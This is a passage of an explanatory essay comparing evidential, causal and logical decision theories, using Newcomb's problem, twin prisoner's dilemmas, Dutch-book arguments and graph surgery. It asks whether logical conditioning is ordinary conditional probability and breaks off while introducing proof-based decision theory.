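# Logical decision theories and ordinary Bayesian conditioning on statements about one's own algorithm

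## What do evidential, causal and logical decision theory each tell an agent to compute?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Its main schools agree that the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of an outcome given the news that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT), the dominant view among specialists, uses the probability that the act would cause the outcome.

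Logical decision theory (LDT) is a newer family of theories that Wei Dai, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, many of them at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have developed since 2009. An LDT agent reasons about its decision algorithm, the procedure that turns its beliefs and goals into a choice, and asks what the world is like if that algorithm produces each possible output. To get from "my algorithm outputs this" to the probability of an outcome, the agent needs an operation called logical conditioning, which LDT's inventors have left partly undefined. It may turn out to be just ordinary conditional probability applied to a statement about the agent's own algorithm.

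### Probability and expected utility

Probability here means degree of belief. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the standard rules. Every proposition gets a number from 0 to 1, and a logically necessary proposition gets 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. An agent that fully obeyed these rules would therefore be certain of every theorem of logic.

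A conditional probability is the degree of belief in one proposition on the supposition that another is true. The ratio formula ties it to unconditional belief:

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a), provided that P(a) > 0.

One can picture belief as mass spread over possible worlds. To suppose a, the agent throws out every world in which a is false and computes what fraction of the remaining mass lies on worlds where o is true. If wind has probability 0.6, and wind together with snow has probability 0.2, then snow has probability one third given wind. When a has no mass, the formula requires dividing by zero and gives no answer. This hardly matters in everyday uses, but it matters a good deal for an agent that can work out in advance what it is going to do.

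Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. In Schwarz's example, a student is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Her utilities are 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

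In the student's case it makes no difference whether one reads "90% if she studies" as a remark about evidence or about causes, because studying is evidence of passing only in so far as it helps her pass. Elsewhere the readings come apart. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, therefore write one formula for all the theories and leave a gap in it:

EU(a) = Σ U(o) · P(a ↪ o)

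The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a. Each theory is a proposal for constructing that scenario.

### Newcomb's problem under EDT and CDT

The standard test case is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the choice, a predictor forecast it and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. The contents will not change now. Suppose the predictor is perfect, the agent knows this, and utility is measured in dollars.

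EDT fills the gap in the formula with P(o | a), the ratio formula applied to the act. Among the worlds in which the agent takes one box, the opaque box is full in all of them, so P($1,000,000 | one-box) = 1 and one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. Among the worlds in which it takes both, the opaque box is always empty, and two-boxing is worth $1,000. The agent takes one box. (Both acts need some probability to begin with, or one of these two figures does not exist.)

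CDT fills the gap with a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a page on the online reference site Arbital, uses a well-known pair of sentences to show how a counterfactual differs from an ordinary conditional. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is surely true, since Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much bolder claim. To judge it, one holds history fixed up to the shooting, changes that single event, and works out what would have followed. Judea Pearl's theory of causal models turns this into a calculation on a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. One removes the arrows leading into the act, sets the act directly, and recomputes only what lies downstream of it.

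In Newcomb's problem, the choice does not causally affect the contents of the opaque box, so the agent's probability p that the box is full stays the same whichever act the agent supposes. One-boxing is therefore worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p.

Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years and still disagree. One-boxers point out that people who reason their way get the million. Two-boxers have a good reply, which Schwarz's chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both boxes, and it seems odd to act against the advice you know a better-informed friend would give. Critics also charge that EDT makes agents "manage the news", in the philosopher David Lewis's phrase. Suppose that a parasite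 makes people fond of cats, so that petting a cat is a sign of infection but cannot cause it. An agent that simply conditions on the act may leave the cat alone, giving up a pleasure to avoid bad news, with no effect on its health.

### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Logical decision theorists accept the complaint about managing the news but still take one box. Arbital states their principle as "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm." Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a good predictor is related to the agent as two working calculators are related to each other. Both calculators will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even on opposite sides of the globe. Neither display causes the other, but they match because both depend on the same fact of arithmetic. Likewise, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure, so the forecast and the choice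 both depend on what that procedure outputs. The parasite has no such model, and its presence does not depend on anyone's reasoning about cats.

Logical decision theory (LDT) has several variants. In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai (2009) set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent has its own source code and asks what would follow if that code returned different outputs on a given input. It does this without first updating its beliefs on the input. In timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky (2010) set out in *Timeless Decision Theory*, the agent adds the output of its own computation to a causal model and supposes different values for it. Yudkowsky and Soares formulated functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017 for academic philosophers, and its recommendations are close to UDT's. In proof-based decision theory, which Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision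 Theory for Computer Scientists* counts as one variant of LDT, the agent takes "my algorithm outputs this" as a premise and looks for what it can prove from it.

Arbital's introduction for philosophers writes FDT as a single formula. With the subscripts dropped, it is:

Q(s) = [ argmax over π in Π of Σ U(o) · P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o) ] (s)

Here s is the agent's sense data, everything it currently observes, and Q is its decision algorithm, the whole calculation now running. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, define a policy, π, as a mapping from observations to actions, so a policy assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. Π is the set of all policies. "Argmax" selects the policy with the largest sum, and the (s) at the far right applies that policy to what the agent has in fact observed, which gives the action the agent takes.

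The rest is ordinary expected utility except for P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o). The corner brackets turn what they enclose into a statement for the algorithm to reason about, here that Q implements the policy π as a matter of logic. The triangle denotes logical conditioning, so the whole expression is the probability of o conditional on that logical fact. Arbital acknowledges that work on an exact algorithm for the triangle is still in progress, but argues that FDT is no worse off than CDT, which philosophers discussed for a long time while taking causal counterfactuals as given.

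The statement "Q = π" is literally self-referential, because it is about Q, and Q is the algorithm that evaluates the formula containing it. Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* makes this more explicit, because its agent supposes that "this computation yields A". In EDT, the agent supposes "I take one box", which is also a statement about the agent, but it describes a bodily movement and leaves out the procedure that led to it. An FDT agent reasons about a description of the procedure it is running. Arbital assumes that the agent knows this description in full, which is possible because a program can contain a complete copy of its own text.

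According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this is not circular, because the agent needs only a name for its output and doesn't have to know the value before deciding. In the same way, a student can write x for the answer to a sum and reason about x before doing the sum.

Newcomb's problem illustrates the formula. The agent observes nothing that bears on the choice, so each policy is a single act and there are two statements to consider. On the supposition that Q outputs one-boxing, the predictor's perfect model of Q also output one-boxing, the opaque box is full, and P(⌜Q = one-box⌝ ▷ $1,000,000) = 1. On the supposition that Q outputs two-boxing, the box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. The FDT agent takes one box because that yields more money.

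These are the same numbers that EDT produced. The two theories also agree when the predictor is imperfect. With the 99% reliable predictor in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both put one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. In this problem, replacing the triangle with a vertical bar changes nothing, so long as both statements about Q have nonzero probability. That is a serious condition, because Q is a fixed algorithm with only one output, and, as Arbital puts it, Q could no more output anything else than 2 + 2 could equal 5.

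### Three separate choices

EDT, CDT and FDT differ in several respects at once, and arguments about them often go wrong for that reason. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (Bensinger, 2021) separates these respects in a conversation between researchers at MIRI and at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI pictured a cube with two options along each axis: algorithm or physical, CDT or EDT, and updateless or updateful. These choices determine what the agent supposes, how it supposes it, and which beliefs it starts from.

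An agent can suppose either a change in its physical act or a change in the output of its algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent supposes a change in its own act alone. If its twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has 2p + 1, so it defects. An agent that supposes a change in the output of the shared algorithm compares only mutual cooperation, where it gets 2, with mutual defection, where it gets 1, so it cooperates.

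Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, first described the logical option as evaluating one's algorithm. Abram Demski of MIRI corrected him, pointing out that an agent cannot change its whole algorithm, so there is little point in ranking alternatives to it. The agent controls, roughly, the mapping from inputs to outputs that the algorithm implements. This matches the formula above, where Q stays fixed and only π varies.

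The theories differ in *which beliefs the agent starts from*, meaning whether it first takes account of what it has seen. One example, from Dai's 2009 post, is counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected outcome of $5,050 ($0 on heads and $10,100 on tails), while a policy of refusing leaves the agent with $100 either way. After the agent sees heads, paying leaves it with nothing and refusing leaves it with $100. An updateless agent uses the calculation from before the toss, so it pays.

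Choosing between policies and not updating on observations are strictly two separate steps, though Arbital treats the first as what makes a theory updateless, as do Soares and Fallenstein. An agent could rank whole policies using beliefs that already include having seen heads, and it would then refuse to pay. When Carlsmith asked for a case that separates such an agent from a properly updateless one, Demski named counterfactual mugging.

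The remaining choice is *how the agent supposes* that Q = π. It can use a conditional, discarding the worlds where the statement is false and considering those that remain. Or it can use a counterfactual, setting the output of Q to π, much as CDT sets the act, and recomputing only what depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares's main equation uses a counterfactual, computed from a graph of logical and causal dependence that somebody has to supply. In a footnote they mention an "evidential version of FDT", which has an ordinary conditioning bar in the equation, but they set it aside because they had no definition of conditional probability that works when the logical statement is false.

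According to Bensinger, the authors never meant FDT to rule out the conditional version; a counterfactual version was just easier to explain. In the same exchange, Demski reported that nearly everyone who has thought about the matter accepts the move from act to algorithm, but that the other two choices are still in dispute. Garrabrant said he partly holds the view that an ideal reasoner would be an updateless EDT agent that identifies with its algorithm. He also suspected that the contrast between CDT and EDT might stop making sense for an agent that correctly identifies with its algorithm.

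Whether logical conditioning is just ordinary conditioning depends only on this last choice. Suppose two agents have the same algorithm-level options and the same starting beliefs, but one conditions on "my algorithm outputs this" and the other uses whatever the triangle stands for. The reduction claim is that they will assign the same probabilities. Many familiar comparisons do not test this claim. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, textbook EDT refuses to pay and FDT pays, but replacing the bar with the triangle is not what makes the difference. An agent that applies the ratio formula to its beliefs from before the toss, and conditions on "my algorithm pays on heads", also pays, because it expects $5,050 from paying and $100 from refusing.

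## Why might logical conditioning be only ordinary conditional probability?

The claim that logical conditioning is only ordinary conditional probability came up in an online discussion of a betting puzzle by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. One participant favoured EDT with some form of updatelessness added, and asked how that would differ from UDT. The only difference the participant could see in Arbital's formula was a vertical bar in place of the triangle. Updatelessness aside, the participant could find no formally specified problem in which EDT and UDT led to different choices.

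Let a be the statement that the agent's algorithm produces a certain output. The participant asked whether, if a implies some statement o, that already means P(o | a) = 1. If so, proof-based decision theory would be an elaborate way to specify conditional probabilities for an agent that draws every logical inference and knows the world, including its own algorithm. That could be useful, but it would never contradict ordinary conditioning.

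### From a proved implication to a conditional probability

As stated, the argument omits a premise, which is that the agent is certain of the implication. If the implication is true but the agent doesn't know it, the conditional probability can be almost anything. A logically omniscient agent meets this requirement because it assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what it is certain of, and so to everything it could prove.

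Now read "a implies o" as a material implication, "not a, or o". Only one combination makes it false, namely a true and o false. If the agent is certain of the implication, it must therefore hold that P(a and not-o) = 0. The worlds where a is true divide into those where o is true and those where it is false, so

P(a) = P(a and o) + P(a and not-o) = P(a and o).

Assume that P(a) > 0, and divide by it:

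P(o | a) = P(a and o) / P(a) = 1.

An agent that knows its own algorithm well may be unable to grant that assumption.

Where the assumption holds, the result also applies to choices. Suppose that for each output a the agent has proved "if Q outputs a, then utility is u", with a particular number for u. Its expected utility conditional on a is then exactly that number, so ranking outputs by what the agent can prove gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary conditioning.

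The converse fails, because a conditional probability can be high when no proof is available. With the predictor who is right 99% of the time, the agent cannot prove the forecast from its own output, but conditioning still gives 0.99. An implication that is only probable may also give a low conditional probability. If the agent's probability for "a implies o" is 1 − ε, the same algebra gives P(o | a) = 1 − ε/P(a). For example, a traveller might be 99% confident in "if I take the left road, I arrive on time", read as a material implication, but give only a 2% chance to taking the left road. The probability of arriving on time given the left road is then 1 − 0.01/0.02, or one half, because most of the traveller's confidence in the implication came from expecting to go right.

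Abram Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* groups the theories in the same way, but by a different argument. Demski describes an "inferential" view, on which an agent should reason about an action just as it would about new information. A Bayesian takes in information by conditioning on it, while a logician adds it as an axiom and sees what follows. On this view, proof-based decision theory is therefore a kind of EDT that uses axioms in place of evidence. Demski thinks the inferential view is probably wrong, but for reasons unrelated to this classification.

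In the online discussion, a supporter of proof-based UDT reversed the relation by describing probabilistic reasoning as a special case of proof-based reasoning. A world that is deterministic except for one coin toss can be treated as two deterministic worlds, one with heads and one with tails, and the agent can be given a preference ordering over pairs of results. Suppose a ticket costs $4 and pays $10 on heads. The agent can prove that buying yields the pair (+$6, −$4) and refusing yields ($0, $0). If its ordering weights the two worlds equally, buying scores $1 and the agent buys. If the ordering gives heads a weight of 0.3, buying scores −$1 and the agent refuses. The proofs are the same in both cases, and the ordering contains everything one would normally say about the coin's fairness. Supporters of UDT call this "probability as caring".

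This reply weakens the reduction claim less than it may seem to, because weights that add up to 1 and multiply utilities are arithmetically a prior, whether they represent beliefs or degrees of concern. The more important difference is that a proof-based agent takes "my algorithm outputs a" as a premise and doesn't need to assign it a probability, whereas the conditioning agent does.

### Betting on the Past

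Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), opens his chapter on deterministic cases with the puzzle that started the discussion. Bob has written a proposition on a slip of paper, and Alice must choose one of two bets on it. The proposition, H, is that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Her winnings in dollars are:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
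| Bet 1 | +10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | +1 | −10 |

A CDT agent treats the past as fixed. Let h be Alice's probability for H. Bet 1 is then worth 10h − (1 − h) = 11h − 1, and Bet 2 is worth h − 10(1 − h) = 11h − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever h is, because it pays $9 more in each column of the table.

Conditioning gives the opposite answer. Alice is certain that something in the past determines her choice, so she takes Bet 2 exactly when H is true. Hence P(H | Bet 2) = 1 and Bet 2 is worth +$1, while P(H | Bet 1) = 0 and Bet 1 is worth −$1. She gets the same values if she supposes an output of her algorithm. From the description of the problem, she can prove "if my algorithm outputs Bet 2, then H" and "if my algorithm outputs Bet 1, then not H", so the result about implications applies provided that she gives each output nonzero probability.

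The participant who proposed the reduction had at first suspected that logical decision theory would differ from EDT here. Alice's algorithm existed yesterday, so its output could perhaps bear on a fact about yesterday. But it did not exist at the birth of the universe, so its output might have no bearing on a bet about that time. Another participant answered that Alice's decision doesn't have to change the past, because there was never a default past in which H was false. By taking Bet 2 she makes H true, and yesterday's world was always one in which H was true. Similarly, a program determines its result without changing its code. On this account, the date of the past state doesn't matter, because Alice influences what follows from that state and not the state itself.

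That is very close to Ahmed's evidential picture. He compares a decision to a choice between roads that were separate all along, and rejects the image of a fork in a single road. The participant who had raised the doubt then asked whether anything still distinguishes the principle from evidential reasoning if one extends it to every process that refers to the agent's algorithm.

The puzzle counts against CDT only if it is worded carefully. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that "the past is such as to cause you to take Bet 2" may amount to little more than "you will take Bet 2, and not by chance". Alice can make that false by taking Bet 1, so she has causal control over it, and a CDT agent would take Bet 2 as well. How Bob settles the bets also matters. If he infers whether H is true just from which bet Alice took, her payoff depends on her act and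 not on the distant past.

McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* uses a version that avoids the first problem. In this version, H describes the intrinsic state of the world at some remote time. Together with certain laws of nature, H entails that the agent takes Bet 2, and not-H entails that the agent takes Bet 1. The agent is almost certain that those are the real laws. CDT still favours Bet 1 by $9. Conditioning still favours Bet 2, though by a little less than before. If each bet is 99% reliable as a sign of the corresponding past, Bet 2 is worth about +$0.89 and Bet 1 about −$0.89. The agent can no longer strictly prove H from its choice, because the laws might be different, but conditioning works without adjustment.

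Philosophers disagree about which bet is right. Ahmed argues in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that Bet 2 is right and that CDT, which favours Bet 1, must be rejected. Boris Kment, whom McNamara cites, finds Bet 1 self-undermining, rather like betting that you will not accept the bet you are accepting. Adam Elga sees a reason to favour Bet 1, because the argument for it has the same form as the argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz has no strong intuition but leans towards Bet 1, arguing that H is in effect a prediction of the agent's choice and that the agent has no control over whether someone made that prediction.

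Logical and ordinary conditioning both lead to Bet 2, so this case doesn't show whether they are the same. McNamara also gets Bet 2 from a causal theory, by letting the context of a decision determine which facts a counterfactual holds fixed. So one can reach the evidential answer here without conditional probability, and anyone who thinks logical conditioning reduces to ordinary conditioning needs a reason to expect the two to agree in general.

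### A Dutch book against disagreement

Demski argues that any agent can be Dutch-booked if its expected utility for an act under a counterfactual supposition differs from its expected utility conditional on the act. A Dutch book is a series of bets that an agent accepts one at a time, although together they lose money whatever happens. The argument applies to TDT's logical counterfactuals as much as to CDT's causal ones. If the argument works, an agent can be exploited unless its logical conditioning gives the same expected values as ordinary conditioning.

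The original version, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, used the Death in Damascus problem. The agent can stay or run, and Death, a perfect predictor, is waiting wherever the agent will be. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed and thinks it has a 50% chance of escape. As it chooses, a bookie offers it a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if it survives. The agent calculates the bet's causal expected value as 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5, so it accepts. After it acts, but before it sees anything new, it conditions on what it did and concludes that it will certainly die. The bookie then offers it 0.5 to give up 3 units if it survives, and it accepts again. The two payments of 3 cancel, so the agent loses 0.5 on the bets whether it lives or dies.

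One critic replied with a case in which the bookie can't exploit the difference between counterfactual and conditional values. An agent gets 0 for going left and −10 for going right, and loses another 1,000 if a cosmic ray strikes it. It goes right so rarely that when it does, a cosmic ray has probably scrambled its circuits. Going right therefore has a counterfactual value of −10 but a conditional value of about −1,010. To exploit this difference, the bookie has to get the agent to go right, perhaps by offering a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without being struck. But the bet makes going right worth +1, so a healthy agent would go right. Going right would then no longer be a sign of a strike, and the difference the bookie meant to exploit would disappear.

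Demski's revised argument reverses the order of the bets, so the agent need not perform the act in question. A Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor illustrates the argument. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent assigns 50% probability to one-boxing. Conditional on one-boxing, it expects $10. Its causal counterfactual for one-boxing holds the opaque box's contents fixed, which gives an expected value of only 0.5 × $10 = $5.

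Before the decision, the bookie offers the agent a contract for $2. If the agent takes one box, the bookie will pay it whatever it gets from the boxes, minus $5. If the agent takes both, the contract pays nothing. The agent is not yet choosing between boxes, so it relies on its ordinary beliefs. There is a 50% chance that it one-boxes, in which case the contract pays $10 − $5 = $5. The contract is therefore worth $2.50 to the agent, so it buys the contract.

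While the agent is deciding, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for $1. The agent now evaluates its options with counterfactuals. If it were to one-box, it would expect $5 from the boxes, and the contract would pay $5 − $5 = $0 on average. If it were to two-box, the contract would pay nothing. Either way it prefers the dollar, so it sells. It paid $2 and got back $1, so it has lost $1 on the contract.

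In general, the first bet is worth P(a) times the gap between the two expected values, and the argument works with any price below that. If the probability of one-boxing is p, the contract in the example is worth 10p(1 − p) dollars. This is $2.50 when p is one half, less than ten cents when p is 1%, and nothing when p is 0. The argument therefore does not constrain what an agent believes about an act it is certain it will not perform, such as one-boxing for a CDT agent that is sure it will two-box.

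An agent that conditions both times is safe from this particular trick because it values the contract the same way before and during the decision. The bookie needs no information the agent lacks, since the strategy uses only the two expected values and the probability of the act.

The argument assumes that the bets do not affect anything else. Buying the contract must not change the probability of one-boxing or the predictor's forecast. The offer to buy it back splits each act into two, one with the sale and one without, and each pair's combined probability must equal that of the original act. The agent must also have reasonable counterfactuals about the bets themselves, because an agent that believed signing a contract would lead to disaster would decline it.

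Demski argues that considering an act isn't the same as learning that one will perform it, and that the agent observes nothing between the two offers. On this view, the agent can't defend its change of mind by saying that considering one-boxing entitles it to use the information that it one-boxes. Even if the agent did learn something, it sells the contract whichever act it considers, and an agent that can foresee selling at a loss whatever it learns should not have bought the contract.

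Another objection is that some agents depart from their preferred act only by accident, because a random mechanism occasionally forces each possible act on them. Such an agent sells the contract only when it chooses deliberately, but the contract's value comes from the accidents, when no sale takes place. The agent therefore suffers no sure loss. Demski accepts this but argues that a decision theory should give good advice to all kinds of agents, including those that don't follow it, and that CDT would still advise someone to accept a losing pair of bets.

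The assumption that the bets change nothing is harder to defend. In the usual Dutch books, the bookie is outside the situation, and the betting does not affect what is being bet on. Here the bets are about the agent's own act, and the bookie is part of the world the agent is reasoning about. Someone who holds a contract that pays on one-boxing has a new reason to one-box, and a good predictor might notice. Demski's remedy is to shrink the stakes, say by a factor of a thousand, so that they can tip only decisions that were already close to a tie. This helps, but a predictor could still react to a tiny contract as easily as to a large one.

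A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* said that the Dutch book was not decisive because of problems with placing the bettor inside the world. Demski called this a sensible position and did not insist that the Dutch book was compelling on its own. Demski thinks the better argument is that one can do a lot with ordinary probabilistic reasoning before having to question it.

Some of the difficulty disappears if the problem includes the seller and the predictor from the start. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. Before the sale, she put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75% reliable. The box the buyer takes therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so the buyer loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25).

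A CDT buyer nevertheless buys. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is one half or more. The buyer expects a profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step to turn the expected loss into a certain one. The boxes go on sale on Tuesday, and on Monday the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. At that point the buyer foresees buying a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 by doing so. The buyer therefore pays the $0.20, although refusing both offers would cost nothing. An outside party can make the prediction and fill the boxes, so that the seller knows no more than the buyer does.

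With suitable sums in the boxes, the seller can profit if the predictor does any better than chance. Causal decision theorists may reply that the buyer could be unpredictable, but a deterministic program is perfectly predictable to a seller who has read its source code. I find it hard to see how a CDT agent of that sort avoids losing money.

This example is less open to the objection about added bets, but it also supports a weaker conclusion. EDT agents refuse to buy, and so do agents that follow other theories that favour one-boxing. The example is therefore evidence against holding the predictor's forecast fixed, but not against a logical counterfactual that lets the forecast vary with the agent's output. Only Demski's more general argument would require such a counterfactual to match ordinary conditioning exactly.

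Demski also has an argument based on experimentation, which doesn't involve a bookie. If an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for an act keep disagreeing, the agent has a reason to try the act and find out which is right. An agent that cares enough about the future, and does not fear that the experiment will be ruinous, should keep testing until the two expectations converge.

Newcomb's problem is a difficulty for this argument, as Demski recognises. Suppose that the agent plays the $10 version repeatedly and believes in the causal counterfactuals. When it one-boxes and receives $10, it concludes that the opaque box was full and that two-boxing would therefore have paid $11. No later round can refute this, because the agent never sees what the other choice would have paid on that occasion. Its belief about the other choice may therefore survive any amount of experience,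 even though experience can correct its expectations about what it does. Demski tried to show that a rival hypothesis, on which two-boxing would have paid $1, must prevail in the long run, but did not succeed.

Demski concludes that the two sets of expectations should agree, but not that an agent should calculate one from the other. Demski wants to keep them as separate operations because there is a problem in which an agent that only conditions seems to go wrong.

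### The ideal reasoner

Some of the people closest to logical decision theory have hoped to reduce it fully to ordinary conditioning. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Rob Bensinger relays Nate Soares's recollection of why Wei Dai declined to be a co-author of the FDT paper. One reason was the paper's emphasis on counterfactuals computed from causal-style graphs. Dai wanted an account that would follow from evidential conditioning, applied to a probability distribution that is uncertain about logic.

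Scott Garrabrant partly holds a similar view, that updateless EDT about one's own algorithm is correct for an ideal reasoner. On this view, EDT is philosophically right in the way Bayesianism is, and CDT is an uglier theory that gives the same answers under ideal conditions. The two theories agree because of what philosophers call the tickle defence. In the case of the cat parasite, someone who has already noticed their own fondness for cats, the "tickle", learns nothing more about whether they are infected from petting a cat. If an agent knows its own motives and is a perfect Bayesian, the misleading correlations between its acts and their hidden causes disappear. Garrabrant said that to make updateless EDT and updateless CDT disagree, one has to "cheat" by giving the agent some odd, non-Bayesian way of forming beliefs.

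Unfortunately, Garrabrant added, all real agents form beliefs in odd, non-Bayesian ways. They are parts of the world they reason about, with limited time and memory, and an agent that naively pretends to be an ideal reasoner can cause a catastrophe. He thinks CDT's structure may be better suited to helping such agents get the right answer despite their faulty beliefs. He treats the choice between conditionals and counterfactuals, like the choices about algorithms and updatelessness, as a choice of tools for approximating what an ideal reasoner would do.

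Demski gave the name "Scott's Paradox" to the combined claim that updateless EDT is right for ideal agents, but that an agent following the advice meant for ideal agents may do badly. Demski expects the paradox to disappear once we have a better concept of the ideal, since a true standard of rationality ought to give sound advice to limited agents that are part of the world. As a step in that direction, Demski mentioned logical inductors, which are reasoners with guarantees about the quality of their beliefs that a large but finite computer could run.

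## How do logical decision theories work out what follows from an algorithm's output?

The reduction claim equates ordinary conditioning with an operation that has no agreed definition, so one can test the claim only against particular proposed definitions. Logical decision theorists have proposed several. The Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents is a good test case for them. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

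### Surgery on a graph

Yudkowsky and Soares adapt Pearl's causal graphs. Each node in these graphs is a variable, and a rule determines its value, or the probability of each value, from the values of the nodes with arrows into it. A CDT agent's graph has nodes only for physical events, while an FDT agent's graph also has nodes for mathematical facts, such as the value of 6288 + 1048. One of these mathematical nodes, F, is the output of the agent's own decision algorithm.

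In the twin dilemma, arrows run from F to the agent's act and to the twin's act, and from both acts to the payoff. To evaluate cooperation, the agent takes three steps:

1. It sets F to "cooperate".
2. It deletes any arrows into F, so that nothing upstream changes to explain the new value.
3. It recomputes everything downstream of F. Both acts become cooperation, and the payoff becomes 2.

Setting F to "defect" gives a payoff of 1 in the same way, so the agent cooperates. A CDT agent performs the surgery on its own act, which has no arrow to the twin's act, so it defects. Intervening on F also works when the twin is only a rough copy. If the twin's act matches F 90% of the time, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

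Ordinary conditioning yields the same numbers here because no arrow runs into F. Step 2 therefore has nothing to delete, and setting F to a value changes the other variables just as learning that value would. The same is true of any graph in which F has no incoming arrows, provided the agent gives each output a nonzero probability. Yudkowsky and Soares's graph for Newcomb's problem is one example.

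The two operations can differ if something upstream of F also affects the payoff by another route. Suppose half of all agents carry a gene that lowers their payoff by 3 units, and carriers' algorithms output cooperation 80% of the time, compared with 20% for non-carriers. Conditional on cooperating, an agent is 80% likely to be a carrier and expects 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4. Conditional on defecting, it expects 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4, so it defects. Surgery on F cuts the link from the gene and leaves the chance of being a carrier at one half. Cooperating is then worth 0.5 and defecting −0.5.

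An agent that knows its own algorithm would have trouble justifying this graph, though. A gene can affect which algorithm somebody has, but it can't affect what a given algorithm outputs, any more than it can affect the sum of 6288 and 1048. Once the agent knows which algorithm it runs, it learns nothing more about the gene from the output, and conditioning and surgery again give the same answer.

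In Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation, the algorithm's output for each possible input has its own node. The agent's observation determines which node it sets, but the agent doesn't also condition on that observation. A fair comparison must therefore leave the observation out of the ordinary conditioning too. Otherwise, the two methods may differ only because one is updateless.

The result of surgery also depends on what counts as a change in the algorithm's output. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives two graphs for twins that share source code. In the first, the change is a physical alteration to the compiled program on one machine, and the twin's machine runs as before. The shared code is a common cause of both policies, so surgery on one policy leaves the other alone, and the agent defects. In the second, the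 change is to how the source code compiles everywhere, so the twin's policy changes too and the agent cooperates. An agent that conditions on its decision cooperates under both graphs, because its decision is evidence about the twin's.

This gives conditioning an advantage, because nobody knows how to find out which logical arrows are right. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for logical arrows and are unsure whether Pearl's framework can provide one. According to MacDermott and colleagues, we can't yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know. An updateless EDT agent needs only correlations, including correlations with its own policy. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only on problems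 that many philosophers suspect of being ill-defined. This judgement covers only the problems people have thought of so far and doesn't prove that the two operations are the same.

### Searching for proofs

In proof-based decision theory, the agent reasons in a formal system instead of using a graph. The system is usually Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers that covers zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A proof of a statement is a finite list of statements that ends with it, where each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, so a computer can check the proof line by line. Because one can encode programs as numbers, arithmetic can express statements such as "this program returns 5". If the program does return 5, that statement has a proof, which spells out the steps of the run.

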